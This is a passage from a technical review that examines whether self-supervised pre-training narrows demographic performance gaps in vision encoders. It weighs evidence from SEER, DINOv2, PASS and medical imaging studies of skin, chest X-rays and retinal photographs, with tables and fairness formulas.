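| Supervised, ImageNet | Whole network | 37.4% | 18.5% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | Whole network | 58.7% | 58.2% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| SEER, 700 million | Whole network | 78.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| SEER, 10 billion | Whole network | 93.0% | 87.3% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
| SEER, 10 billion | Linear classifier only | 94.9% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | Linear classifier only | 97.3% | 97.7% | 86.1% | 84.0% |

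Removing the labels raised the rate for every group, but much more for women. The gap between women and men grew from 1 point to 15 among people with lighter skin, and from 8 to 27 among people with darker skin. SwAV therefore has clearly better worst-group performance than the supervised encoder (32.2% against 17.5%) but worse subgroup disparity.

Beards may account for part of this gap. The test puts "beard" in a separate category of possibly human labels, and *DINOv2* attributes the high rate of such labels among men to "beard". Since a classifier divides its probability among all the labels, a high probability for "beard" leaves less for "face", even though the classifier has not mistaken the man for an animal.

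Most of the larger SEER's gap between women and men with darker skin probably arose in fine-tuning. When the whole network was fine-tuned, darker-skinned men received a human label 57.2% of the time and the gap was 36 points. With the encoder frozen, the men's rate was 86.6% and the gap was 8 points. Different teams produced these two rows and may have used different training settings, but the encoder was the same. Meta also warns in its DINOv2 model card that fine-tuning will probably make biases worse, because it adjusts the features to the fine-tuning labels.

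### Household objects in rich and poor homes

The third test uses Dollar Street, whose photographs come from 289 homes in 54 countries. The researchers fine-tuned each encoder on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object and checked whether the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions. They calculated accuracy for each home before averaging across homes, so that homes with more photographs would not count more. The poorest group has 62 homes and the richest has 50.

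Accuracy on images from the poorest homes rose from 48.3% for the supervised encoder to 59.7% for the larger SEER. For the richest homes it rose from 77.9% to 86.6%, so the gap narrowed only from 29.6 points to 26.9. The bigger network made little difference, since the smaller SEER had almost the same accuracy and a gap of 26.5 points.

Goyal and colleagues put more weight on relative improvement, which was 24% in the poorest homes and 11% in the richest. This makes the result look more equal than it is, because the same number of points is a larger percentage of a low score. The classifier's error rate fell proportionally more in the richest homes, by 39% (from 22.1% to 13.4%), compared with 22% in the poorest (from 51.7% to 40.3%).

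The SEER study did not run this test on SwAV, so it cannot separate the effect of the missing labels from that of the new pictures. The companion study ran it and found that self-supervised training on ImageNet beat supervised training on the same pictures in every income group and region, with larger relative gains in poorer homes. Self-supervised encoders trained on about a million pictures also beat supervised ones at all three network sizes. This is the best evidence in either study that removing labels can help disadvantaged groups.

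But training without labels could help even if the annotators were perfect, so the benefit need not come from avoiding annotation bias. Suppose a photograph of a Western stove is correctly labelled "stove". Supervised training on such pictures teaches the network what distinguishes Western stoves from other Western objects, and it may ignore details that would help it recognize a cooking fire in a poorer home. Self-supervised training doesn't use these categories, so the network may keep more of those details.

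More pictures also helped. An encoder trained on a million Instagram pictures did slightly worse than SwAV on ImageNet, and the largest improvement came between 32 million pictures and a billion. In the gender test, most of the improvement had come by 32 million. Household objects vary widely around the world, so a network may need many more pictures to see enough of the rarer kinds.

### Changing the pictures by removing the people

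Developers can also change the pictures by leaving out people. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a collection of 1.44 million Flickr pictures, to replace ImageNet in self-supervised pre-training. They started from 100 million pictures, kept those with a suitable licence, and used detection software to discard any with a face or a body. They then kept at most 80 pictures from each photographer and paid annotators to look for people the software had missed. They did not use search engines or category labels to choose pictures, which removes two of the human choices that remain in "unlabelled" ImageNet.

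To see how much this reduced accuracy, they trained the contrastive method MoCo on PASS, on ImageNet, and on ImageNet with the people removed. The first four columns of results come from linear probes. The last column scores how well each network detected people in COCO after fine-tuning (higher is better).

| Pre-training images | Places | Flowers | Dried plants | Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | Detecting people |
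|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.1% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 91.6% | 55.5 |
| ImageNet without people | 50.6% | 90.3% | 42.5% | 90.7% | 55.4 |
| PASS | 52.8% | 89.2% | 46.5% | 81.0% | 55.5 |

Removing people from ImageNet hardly changed the results, even for detecting people. PASS did better than ImageNet on two of the four recognition tasks but much worse on CIFAR-10, probably because all ten of CIFAR-10's categories also appear in ImageNet. Asano and colleagues also made a version of PASS that kept people in, and they appeared in 57% of its pictures. This version scored 55.6 for detecting people, almost the same as PASS.

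Training on PASS, whose pictures contain no people, should remove the source of the associations that Steed and Caliskan found in networks trained on ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy. But Asano and colleagues did not compare performance between groups of people, and they warn that treating PASS as free of bias could lead to "spurious claims of fairness". Most of the pictures with a recorded location come from the United States, Europe and Japan, so there is little reason to expect better results on objects from poor homes.

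An encoder pre-trained on PASS might even look unfair in SEER's gender test. Because it was trained without faces, it may be bad at distinguishing women from men, and would then match many faces wrongly even if it had no stereotypes. Fine-tuning on labelled pictures of people could also introduce stereotypes. Asano and colleagues released their trained encoders, including one trained with SwAV, so other researchers could run all three of SEER's tests on them.

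### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Meta's newer encoders do better than SEER on Dollar Street. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and *DINOv3* (2025) describes its successor, which has seven billion parameters. The table also includes an encoder from *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), trained with the DINOv2 method on ImageNet's 1,000-category subset. The last column is the error rate in the poorest homes divided by the error rate in the richest.

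| Encoder | Pre-training images | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet subset | 48.3% | 77.9% | 29.6 points | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 method | ImageNet subset | 48.6% | 79.1% | 30.5 points | 2.5 |
| SEER, 10 billion | Instagram | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | Selected web pictures | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | Selected web pictures | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 3.3 |

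The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes is about eight points smaller with DINOv3 than with the supervised encoder. The gap between Europe and Africa has also narrowed, from 22 points to 14. These are improvements for people in poorer homes, but errors have become proportionally more unequal. DINOv3 makes more than three times as many mistakes in the poorest homes as in the richest, compared with a little over twice as many for the supervised encoder.

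The second row of the table gives reason to doubt Meta's model card, which credits improvements in DINOv2 to a training method that does not use annotations. When the DINOv2 method learned from the ImageNet subset, it did no better in the poorest homes than the supervised encoder had. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* then trained the same network in the same way on the full ImageNet. Accuracy in the poorest homes rose from 48.6% to 65.1%, close to DINOv2's own score, and accuracy in middle-income homes rose from 68.3% to 82.6%.

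The second comparison is strong evidence that the pictures matter, because the method and the network stayed the same. It does not show which property of the pictures was responsible, because the full ImageNet is about eleven times larger than the subset and also includes the categories that the Dollar Street test uses. The comparison between the first two rows is weaker because the two encoders have different designs, and the supervised one was fully fine-tuned while the other stayed frozen. The companion study's test of SwAV is better evidence on the effect of labels alone, and it found an advantage in removing them.

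Neither DINO report includes a supervised encoder trained on the same pictures, so their results cannot show whether the gains come from the missing labels or the different images. Meta also used labelled datasets to choose those pictures. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises both models because their developers used pictures from standard test collections as search queries to gather similar ones from the web. Meta has acknowledged that DINOv2's pictures may have inherited biases from the datasets used to select them, including ImageNet.

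Careful selection of the training pictures may also have helped. Meta later compared DINOv2, SEER and OpenCLIP, a CLIP model, on FACET, a test of how well models recognise people in different roles. All three recognised nurses more often when the person looked stereotypically female, by 16.9 points for DINOv2, 21.4 for SEER and 23.9 for OpenCLIP. Meta suggests that SEER's larger gap than DINOv2's might reflect a lack of diversity in its social media pictures. Yet Goyal and colleagues had used the diversity of those same pictures to explain why SEER was fairer than models trained on ImageNet. Neither explanation is backed by an experiment that varies only the diversity of the pictures.

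## Whether gaps between patient groups shrink in medical imaging

Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, and some record race, so researchers can score a medical classifier separately for each group. Several teams have used these records to test whether self-supervised pre-training narrows the gaps between groups, and their results range from clearly smaller gaps to slightly larger ones. The results differ partly because developers also use "self-supervised" for encoders that learned from labelled photographs or from radiologists' written reports.

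### Skin conditions and tissue slides

The result most favourable to self-supervised pre-training comes from a study of skin conditions. In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) built classifiers that sort photographs from a US tele-dermatology service into 26 common skin conditions and an "other" category. They used SimCLR to pre-train an encoder on ImageNet without its labels, and then on 454,295 unlabelled skin photographs. Some versions had a further pre-training step that treated two photographs of the same patient as a matching pair, which required patient identities but no diagnoses. They then fine-tuned the whole network on 15,340 cases labelled by dermatologists and tested it on 4,146 others.

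Azizi and colleagues compared accuracy across four skin types (white, beige, brown and dark brown). A classifier that started from supervised ImageNet pre-training did worse on the rarer types. The self-supervised classifiers did much better on those types, which narrowed the gap. The team published this result as a chart and called it exploratory.

Pre-training without labels may explain only part of the improvement, because the self-supervised encoder was also trained on hundreds of thousands of skin photographs. A large network reached 63.4% overall accuracy when pre-trained on ImageNet with labels, and 66.4% when pre-trained on the same pictures without them. Adding the skin photographs, same-patient pairs and longer training raised accuracy to 70.0%. So a little under half of the overall gain came without changing the pictures. These figures cover all patients, and the split may be different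 for darker skin. The test labels also came from dermatologists. If dermatologists misjudge some conditions more often on dark skin, the test labels contain those mistakes too, and more even accuracy shows only that the classifier agrees with dermatologists more evenly across skin tones.

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, a follow-up by Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), applied a similar method, called REMEDIS, to six medical tasks. REMEDIS still relies on labels, because its encoder learns from those of JFT-300M, a collection of several hundred million everyday pictures, before it learns from unlabelled medical images. On skin conditions, its top three guesses included the right diagnosis 92.6% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a supervised network pre-trained on JFT-300M alone. On patients from Australian skin cancer clinics, without further training, the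 figures were 76.3% and 75.5%. Overall figures like these are a poor guide to gaps between patient groups, because a gain of 0.3 points across all patients could come from a gain of 6 points in a group that makes up 5% of them, or from gains only in other groups.

In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai reached a less favourable conclusion about skin images. They used two datasets, ISIC-2019 (25,331 images) and Fitzpatrick17k (16,577 images, with more dark skin). They pre-trained encoders on one dataset without labels, using six methods, and fine-tuned them on the same dataset or the other. For comparison, they trained networks on the labels without pre-training. When pre-training and fine-tuning used the same dataset, both kinds of network saw the same images and labels, so the experiment tests the effect of adding label-free pre-training. It does not test the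 effect of replacing labelled pre-training with it.

The weakness lies in the measure. Seth and Pai used demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier gives a diagnosis to each group:

$$\text{difference} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the skin type. Perfect parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Neither formula includes the true diagnosis, so if a disease is more common in people with pale skin, a classifier that makes no mistakes will fall short of parity. The table gives the average change relative to the networks without self-supervised pre-training, with the spread after the ± sign.

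| Fine-tuning images | Pre-training method | Change in difference (lower is fairer) | Change in ratio (higher is fairer) | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-2019 | Contrastive and similar | +0.009 ± 0.025 | −0.017 ± 0.041 | +0.047 |
| ISIC-2019 | Masked images | −0.026 ± 0.014 | +0.049 ± 0.026 | +0.027 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Contrastive and similar | +0.011 ± 0.035 | +0.146 ± 0.082 | +0.083 |
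| Fitzpatrick17k | Masked images | +0.003 ± 0.024 | +0.158 ± 0.098 | +0.047 |

Seth and Pai's averages hardly support their conclusion that pre-training improves performance but reduces fairness somewhat. The difference rose in three rows, each time by less than the spread, and the ratio improved in three rows. On Fitzpatrick17k the difference got slightly worse while the ratio got much better, which can happen when a classifier starts to recognise rare conditions. If the share of patients it diagnoses with a condition rises from 1% to 5% in one group and from 5% to 10% in another, the difference grows from 4 points to 5, but the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

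They also conclude that pre-training on more pictures of dark skin made the classifiers fairer. But for the masked-image methods, the ratio improved more after pre-training on ISIC-2019, the collection with less dark skin, whichever collection they used for fine-tuning.

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which hospitals can scan and pass to a classifier. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* announced a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of such classifiers by Vaidya and colleagues. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI*, standard classifiers were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients, and self-supervised foundation models closed part of the gap. Foundation models usually learn from far more images than standard encoders do, so the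 improvement may not come from training without labels.

Another study, from Harvard Medical School, found that major pathology models performed unequally by gender, race and age. CLP Magazine reports that the four models tested could predict patients' demographics from the slides, which human pathologists consider practically impossible. The Harvard team reduced the bias with a separate method, FAIR-Path.

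### Chest X-rays and the choice of images

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared six encoders on chest X-rays. Three had learned from everyday pictures and three from X-rays, either alone or after everyday pictures. The team fine-tuned each encoder on 76,205 CheXpert images and tested it on 38,240, which they resampled so that every group had the same mix of diseases. They averaged the AUC over 14 labels and defined the gap as the highest group AUC minus the lowest. The groups were women and men, and White, Asian and Black patients.

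They found that pre-training on X-rays made classifiers more accurate but less fair. All four encoders in their main comparison were pre-trained without labels. Two used MAE, a masked-image method, and two used MoCo, a contrastive method. For each method, one encoder was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on X-rays. The comparison therefore tests the choice of pre-training images and can't show whether removing labels helps. The table gives AUC and gaps in points out of 100. The last two rows are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

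| Encoder | Pre-training images | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 79.3 | 0.92 | 2.77 |
| MAE | ChestX-ray14 | 80.0 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| MAE | CheXpert | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| MAE | ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert | 81.4 | 1.29 | 2.82 |
| Ensemble | Everyday pictures | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Ensemble | Medical images | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

The differences are small. MAE's racial gap was 2.77 points after pre-training on ImageNet and 2.82 after pre-training on both X-ray collections, and Khan and colleagues give no margins of error. The models with larger gaps may also have performed better for every group. All six models did worse on women than on men. If the overall AUC lies about midway between the two, women's AUC was roughly 80.0 with the everyday-picture ensemble and 80.9 with the medical one, so a hospital choosing by the gap alone would pick the ensemble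 that performs worse for women. The two ensembles' racial gaps differ by only 0.18 points, while the medical ensemble's overall AUC is 1.2 points higher, so the racial group with the lowest AUC probably also did better with the medical ensemble.

The study includes a supervised encoder, BiT, which was trained with labels on the full ImageNet and had smaller gaps by both sex and race than REMEDIS. But REMEDIS was also trained on labelled images before X-rays, so its larger gaps cannot be attributed to the absence of labels.

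Khan and colleagues also tested whether the gaps came from pre-training or fine-tuning. White patients supplied 78% of the images, Asian patients 15% and Black patients 7%, so the researchers discarded images until the three groups were the same size. After fine-tuning on this smaller set, every pre-trained encoder had a smaller racial gap than a network trained from scratch. Encoders pre-trained on everyday pictures still had smaller gaps than those pre-trained on X-rays in most comparisons, which suggests that pre-training on X-rays had some effect. However, balancing the groups did not correct the labels, which came from the error-prone CheXpert labeller.

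Giving those labels more influence over the encoder did not widen the gaps. With a linear probe on the frozen ImageNet version of MAE, the AUC was 66.7, the gap by sex was 2.59 points, and the racial gap was 3.00 points. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the AUC to 79.3 and narrowed the gaps to 0.92 and 2.77 points. If biased task labels had caused most of the measured gap, one would expect smaller gaps with the frozen encoder. However, the test labels came from the same software, so a classifier that copied the software's mistakes would have been marked correct.

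Critics of medical foundation models often cite *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, in which Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested an encoder trained on everyday pictures and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Its developers used *supervised* contrastive learning, which pairs an image with other images that have the same label instead of with an altered copy of itself. The labels were "normal" and "abnormal", which software had extracted from radiology reports. If the software marks a sick patient as normal, training pulls that patient's image towards those of healthy people. Because this encoder learned from labels during pre-training, its failures are not evidence against label-free methods.

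Glocker and colleagues scored classifiers built on this encoder by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For recognising X-rays with no disease, the classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average over all groups. For fluid around the lungs, they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. An ordinary network, pre-trained on everyday pictures and fine-tuned on CheXpert, had smaller gaps and better overall scores. The comparison was uneven because the foundation model's developers let outsiders obtain its features but not retrain it, so its encoder had to stay frozen while the ordinary network could adapt fully to CheXpert.

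### Radiologists' reports as annotation

A more recent chest X-ray model, CheXzero, learned from images paired with radiologists' reports on them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it self-supervised because its developers used no list of diagnoses. They suggest that such models could, in theory, inherit less human labelling bias. But the reports still contain radiologists' judgements of what the X-rays show, which can be as wrong as the diagnoses on a list.

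The loss function shows where that judgement enters. CheXzero began with the weights of CLIP, and models of this type lower a loss of the form

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, t_k)/\tau)},$$

where $v_i$ stands for the features of an X-ray, $t_i$ for the features of its report, and $k$ runs over all the reports in the batch. It looks like SimCLR's loss, except that a text has replaced the second copy of the image.

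A batch might contain two X-rays and their reports, one describing pneumonia and the other clear lungs. The first X-ray comes from a woman with pneumonia, and its features have a similarity of 0.9 to the pneumonia report and 0.1 to the other. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the loss for this image is 0.18 if her report is the one describing pneumonia. If her radiologist missed the disease and wrote the other report, the loss is 1.78, and training will move her image's features towards those of the clear-lungs report. SimCLR's loss would be the same in both cases. If radiologists miss pneumonia more often in women, CheXzero can learn to miss it more often in women too.

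Learning from reports does avoid the errors of label-extraction software, but it leaves the radiologist's own mistakes in place.

CheXzero needs no fine-tuning. To check for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match. Yang and colleagues tested it on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on underdiagnosis, in which the model wrongly clears a sick patient, and measured how much the underdiagnosis rate differed between groups.

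Their most relevant comparison was between CheXzero and a DenseNet, a conventional network trained on disease labels. The two models were about equally good at recognising X-rays with no disease on MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital (AUC 0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the DenseNet). On MIMIC patients whom neither model had seen, CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups for every characteristic and task. On the other four collections, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps.

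CheXzero may have been fairer on MIMIC because it was trained on similar images from other patients in that collection. It was usually less fair on the other collections. The test labels may also have contributed. Software extracted MIMIC's test labels from reports written at the same hospital as the reports CheXzero learned from. If those reports understate disease in some group, the model will share the error and look fairer than it is. In three of the other collections, doctors labelled at least some of the images directly. Neither explanation is certain, because the two models also differed in design, starting weights and how they made predictions.

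Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.917 for an enlarged central chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did, especially between white men and Black women. The published p-values, as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are implausible for 666 images and probably reflect the 1,000 random resamples the team drew from them. Three radiologists are also a small sample. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that CheXzero's gaps merely reproduce human ones.

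On MIMIC, the model wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others. This error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Such age gaps can arise even without biased reports, because disease is less common in young people. A model that estimates risk accurately will give many of them lower scores, so a single cut-off for all ages will miss a larger share of the young people who are ill.

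Yang and colleagues ran a wider test on PadChest, the Spanish collection, using 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. Underdiagnosis differed between women and men by more than 5 points for 31 of them, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck. Only 163 images showed one, and probably very few of those came from young adults, so one or two errors could have produced this gap.

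CheXzero's features also contained demographic information about the patients. A linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92, membership of the 18-to-40 age group with 0.94 and whether a patient was Black with 0.78. Radiologists who looked at the same 480 X-rays guessed race only slightly better than chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that this information drives the underdiagnosis gaps. Adding a patient's group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

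### Eye photographs from London and Shanghai

In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of images matters when pre-training uses no labels or reports. They pre-trained matching encoders on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. One was trained on 904,170 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the other on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. They used two self-supervised methods, MAE and DINOv2, and kept every other setting the same.

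The London patients had an average age of 69, slightly more than half were women, and the group was ethnically mixed. The Shanghai patients had an average age of 47, 37% were women, and all were Chinese. If an encoder works best for the kinds of patients most common in its training data, the Shanghai encoder should have done worse on older patients, women, and everyone who was not Chinese.

The results supported only the prediction about age. Zhou and colleagues tested both encoders on detecting diabetic retinopathy, which affects the retina's blood vessels, and diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the retina's centre, in other patients from the London hospital. The table shows the linear-probe results for retinopathy.

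| Patient's age | Share of London images | Share of Shanghai images | Encoder with the higher AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | Shanghai, by 0.073 |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | Little difference |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | London, by 0.047 |

The encoder from Shanghai worked better for young London patients than the one from their own hospital. Switching between the two encoders changed the difference in AUC between young and old patients by 0.12, although neither encoder used diagnoses during pre-training. Labels cannot explain this large effect, because both encoders used the same labels in the second stage.

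Sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. The Shanghai encoder, which was trained on no white patients, beat the London one by 0.111 in AUC at detecting macular oedema in white patients. It also did better on women in some tests, despite being trained on fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on the encoders' features, which separated young patients from old ones but hardly separated women from men. Because retinas change visibly with age, an encoder trained on few young retinas lacks information that older ones can't supply, but training on men's retinas may provide nearly everything it needs for women's.

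The two collections also differed in their cameras and in how common diabetic retinopathy was. About 8.7% of the London patients had it, compared with 1.4% in Shanghai, where the images came from community screening. To isolate age, the team replaced a third of the London images with 300,000 artificial photographs of young retinas. The encoder pre-trained on this mix detected retinopathy in young patients significantly better, both with a linear probe and after full fine-tuning. The result supports the explanation based on age, although the artificial images imitated those of young people from Shanghai and may have brought in other features of that collection.

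Zhou and colleagues had no supervised encoder to compare with. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) tested a wider range of encoders, 34 in all, on 39 tasks from 21 public collections of eye images. These included label-free encoders such as DINOv2, encoders trained on captions, and encoders trained on images of retinas, chest X-rays or tissue slides. They also included an ordinary ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and another with random starting weights. Zoellin, Merk and György trained each classifier three times.

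Several of the collections recorded age or sex. In those with data on sex, women made up 55% to 65% of the patients, and the classifiers were generally more accurate for them. When Zoellin and colleagues plotted each encoder's accuracy for one group against its accuracy for the other, the points lay close together, mostly along a line. Every encoder had a similar gap on a given collection, whatever it had learned from. If labels in pre-training were an important cause of the gaps, encoders that had used them should have had different gaps from those that had not.

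This counts against any large fairness benefit from label-free pre-training in ophthalmology, but Zoellin and colleagues could have missed smaller differences. They judged the gaps from their charts and measured only accuracy, which combines missed disease with false alarms. They also split patients at age 60, which puts a 35-year-old in the same group as a 58-year-old, while the effects in the London and Shanghai study appeared below 40 and above 70. Both results could therefore be correct, because encoders with similar gaps between broad age groups may still differ in how well they work for the youngest patients.

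### Why the results disagree

The studies changed different things. The table lists what the main comparisons have to do with labels.

| Study | Was pre-training label-free? | Compared with | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues, skin, 2021 | Yes | Pre-training on ImageNet labels | Added skin photographs |
| Seth and Pai, skin | Yes | No self-supervised stage | An extra stage of training |
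| Khan and colleagues, X-rays | Yes, in the main comparison | Label-free encoders trained on other images | The images |
| Glocker and colleagues, X-rays | No, it used extracted labels | A fully fine-tuned network | Frozen encoder, different images |
| Yang and colleagues, X-rays | No, it used reports | A supervised network | Design, starting weights, no fine-tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues, eyes | Yes | A label-free encoder from another city | The images |
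| Zoellin and colleagues, eyes | For some encoders | 34 encoders of many kinds | Images, design and size |

In the two studies that kept pre-training label-free and varied only the images, the gaps between patient groups changed with the images. Khan and colleagues' encoders pre-trained on X-rays did relatively better on White and Asian patients, who supplied most of the X-rays, while those pre-trained on everyday pictures did relatively better on Black patients. The London and Shanghai encoders did relatively better on the age groups most common in their pre-training images. So when a self-supervised medical encoder is more or less fair than a supervised one, the patients in its pre-training images are a likely reason, and the lack of labels may not be a cause.

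The result can reverse depending on where researchers test a model, as it did for CheXzero. Haoran Zhang led an earlier study of fairness in medical classifiers with Yuzhe Yang, the first author of the CheXzero study. In MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own data, because a developer's fairness guarantees may not hold for a different population. A study that tests only on patients from the training hospital could make either kind of pre-training look better than it would elsewhere.

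The number of labelled images may also matter. In a 2024 experiment by Queiroz and colleagues, bias grew as the amount of labelled data shrank. In Yfantidou and colleagues' health time series, the self-supervised model had no advantage when labels were scarcest. This is a problem for medicine, where needing fewer labels is a main reason for using such encoders. In the 2021 skin study, one self-supervised network matched the supervised baseline's overall accuracy with only 20% of the labelled cases, but that comparison did not cover the gap between skin types.

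Most of these studies also used test labels that could share the bias being studied. If label-free pre-training helped a classifier find disease that the CheXpert labeller had missed in the oldest patients, the test would count those correct diagnoses as false alarms. Some collections have better test labels. Yang and colleagues had about 45,000 X-rays labelled directly by doctors, enough to repeat the comparison between supervised and label-free encoders without relying on software for the test labels.

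## Which training choices change subgroup gaps

If biased fine-tuning labels cause most of a classifier's subgroup disparity, freezing the encoder should reduce it, because the labels then train only the last layer. Results so far are mixed. Khan and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers had wider subgroup gaps with a frozen encoder, while Yfantidou and colleagues got their fairest results on health data by freezing part of the encoder. CelebA allows a broader test because each face has 40 labels.

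### Five ways to fine-tune the same encoder

Ramapuram and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it in five ways on the same images and labels. For comparison, they trained a supervised ResNet-50 with an equal computing budget. They scored each network with

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the people whom the classifier correctly credits with an attribute, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. Correct "no" answers don't count, so a classifier can't score well on a rare attribute such as baldness by always answering "no". A classifier that detects 70 of 100 sick women and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.78. If it detects 90 of 100 sick men with as many false alarms, its F1 for men is 0.90.

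The team used each attribute in turn to divide people into two groups. They compared, for instance, how well a classifier recognised hats on bald people and on everyone else. With $t$ for the attribute to recognise and $c$ for the one that defines the groups, the two measures are

$$F_1^{\text{gap}}(t,c) = |F_1(t \mid c) - F_1(t \mid \neg c)|, \qquad F_1^{\text{worst}}(t,c) = \min\big(F_1(t \mid c),\, F_1(t \mid \neg c)\big).$$

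Forty attributes give 40 × 39, or 1,560, pairs. For each grouping, the team averaged the scores over the other 39 attributes. The table shows the median across all 40 groupings and the results for bald people (2% of the images) versus everyone else.

| Training | What changes in the encoder | Worst-group F1, median | Worst-group F1, bald or not | F1 gap, bald or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, frozen | Nothing | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
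| Self-supervised | Batch-normalisation statistics | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Self-supervised | Statistics, plus learned scales and shifts | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Self-supervised | Statistics, plus skip connections | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Self-supervised, fully fine-tuned | Everything | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Supervised | Everything | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Freezing the whole encoder was by far the worst choice. More fine-tuning helped the worst-served group, and for bald people it also nearly halved the gap. The median gap doesn't show this, since it stayed between 0.03 and 0.04 throughout. Between people who wore lipstick and people who didn't, the frozen encoder had a gap of 0.00, but only because it did equally badly for both groups. Its worst-group F1 was 0.40, while every other network reached at least 0.63.

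Self-supervised pre-training and supervised training gave similar results. Their medians differed by 0.01, which is too little to favour either, especially without margins of error.

The biggest improvement, from 0.43 to 0.69, came from changing the batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages calculated from the images without using the labels. Letting the labels change the encoder as well added another 0.03 to the median, though it added 0.09 for the split by baldness. These results show no sign that the labels' influence on the encoder harmed any group, but the test labels may share the training labels' bias, which would hide such harm.

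Most of the groups are also defined by features that fairness research seldom considers, such as wavy hair or big lips, and annotators decided who had them. Gender is an exception, and it shows the same pattern. The worst-group F1 for women and men was 0.37 with a frozen encoder and 0.65 with either full fine-tuning or supervised training.

### What batch normalisation does

Batch normalisation is a step between a network's layers that keeps features on a similar scale. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, write it as

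$$BN(x) = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is a feature's mean, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. A finished classifier may have to judge one image at a time, so the network also stores running averages of both and uses those instead.

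Ramapuram and colleagues say that batch normalisation tends to favour groups with more images. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the images and group B supplies the rest. A feature averages 2 in group A and 6 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The overall mean is 2.4 and the overall standard deviation is about 1.56. After normalisation, group A averages −0.26 and group B averages 2.30. Later layers learn mostly from values close to zero, so they may handle group B's images less well. *Compound Batch Normalization for Long-tailed Image Classification* (2022) makes a similar argument about rare categories and proposes fitting several distributions to the features instead of one.

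The CelebA results give little support to this explanation, though it is plausible. If the stored averages mainly harmed small groups, updating them should have helped most where one group was rare. But worst-group F1 rose by 0.26 when images were split by baldness, where the smaller group is 2% of the images, and by 0.25 when they were split by gender, where it is 42%.

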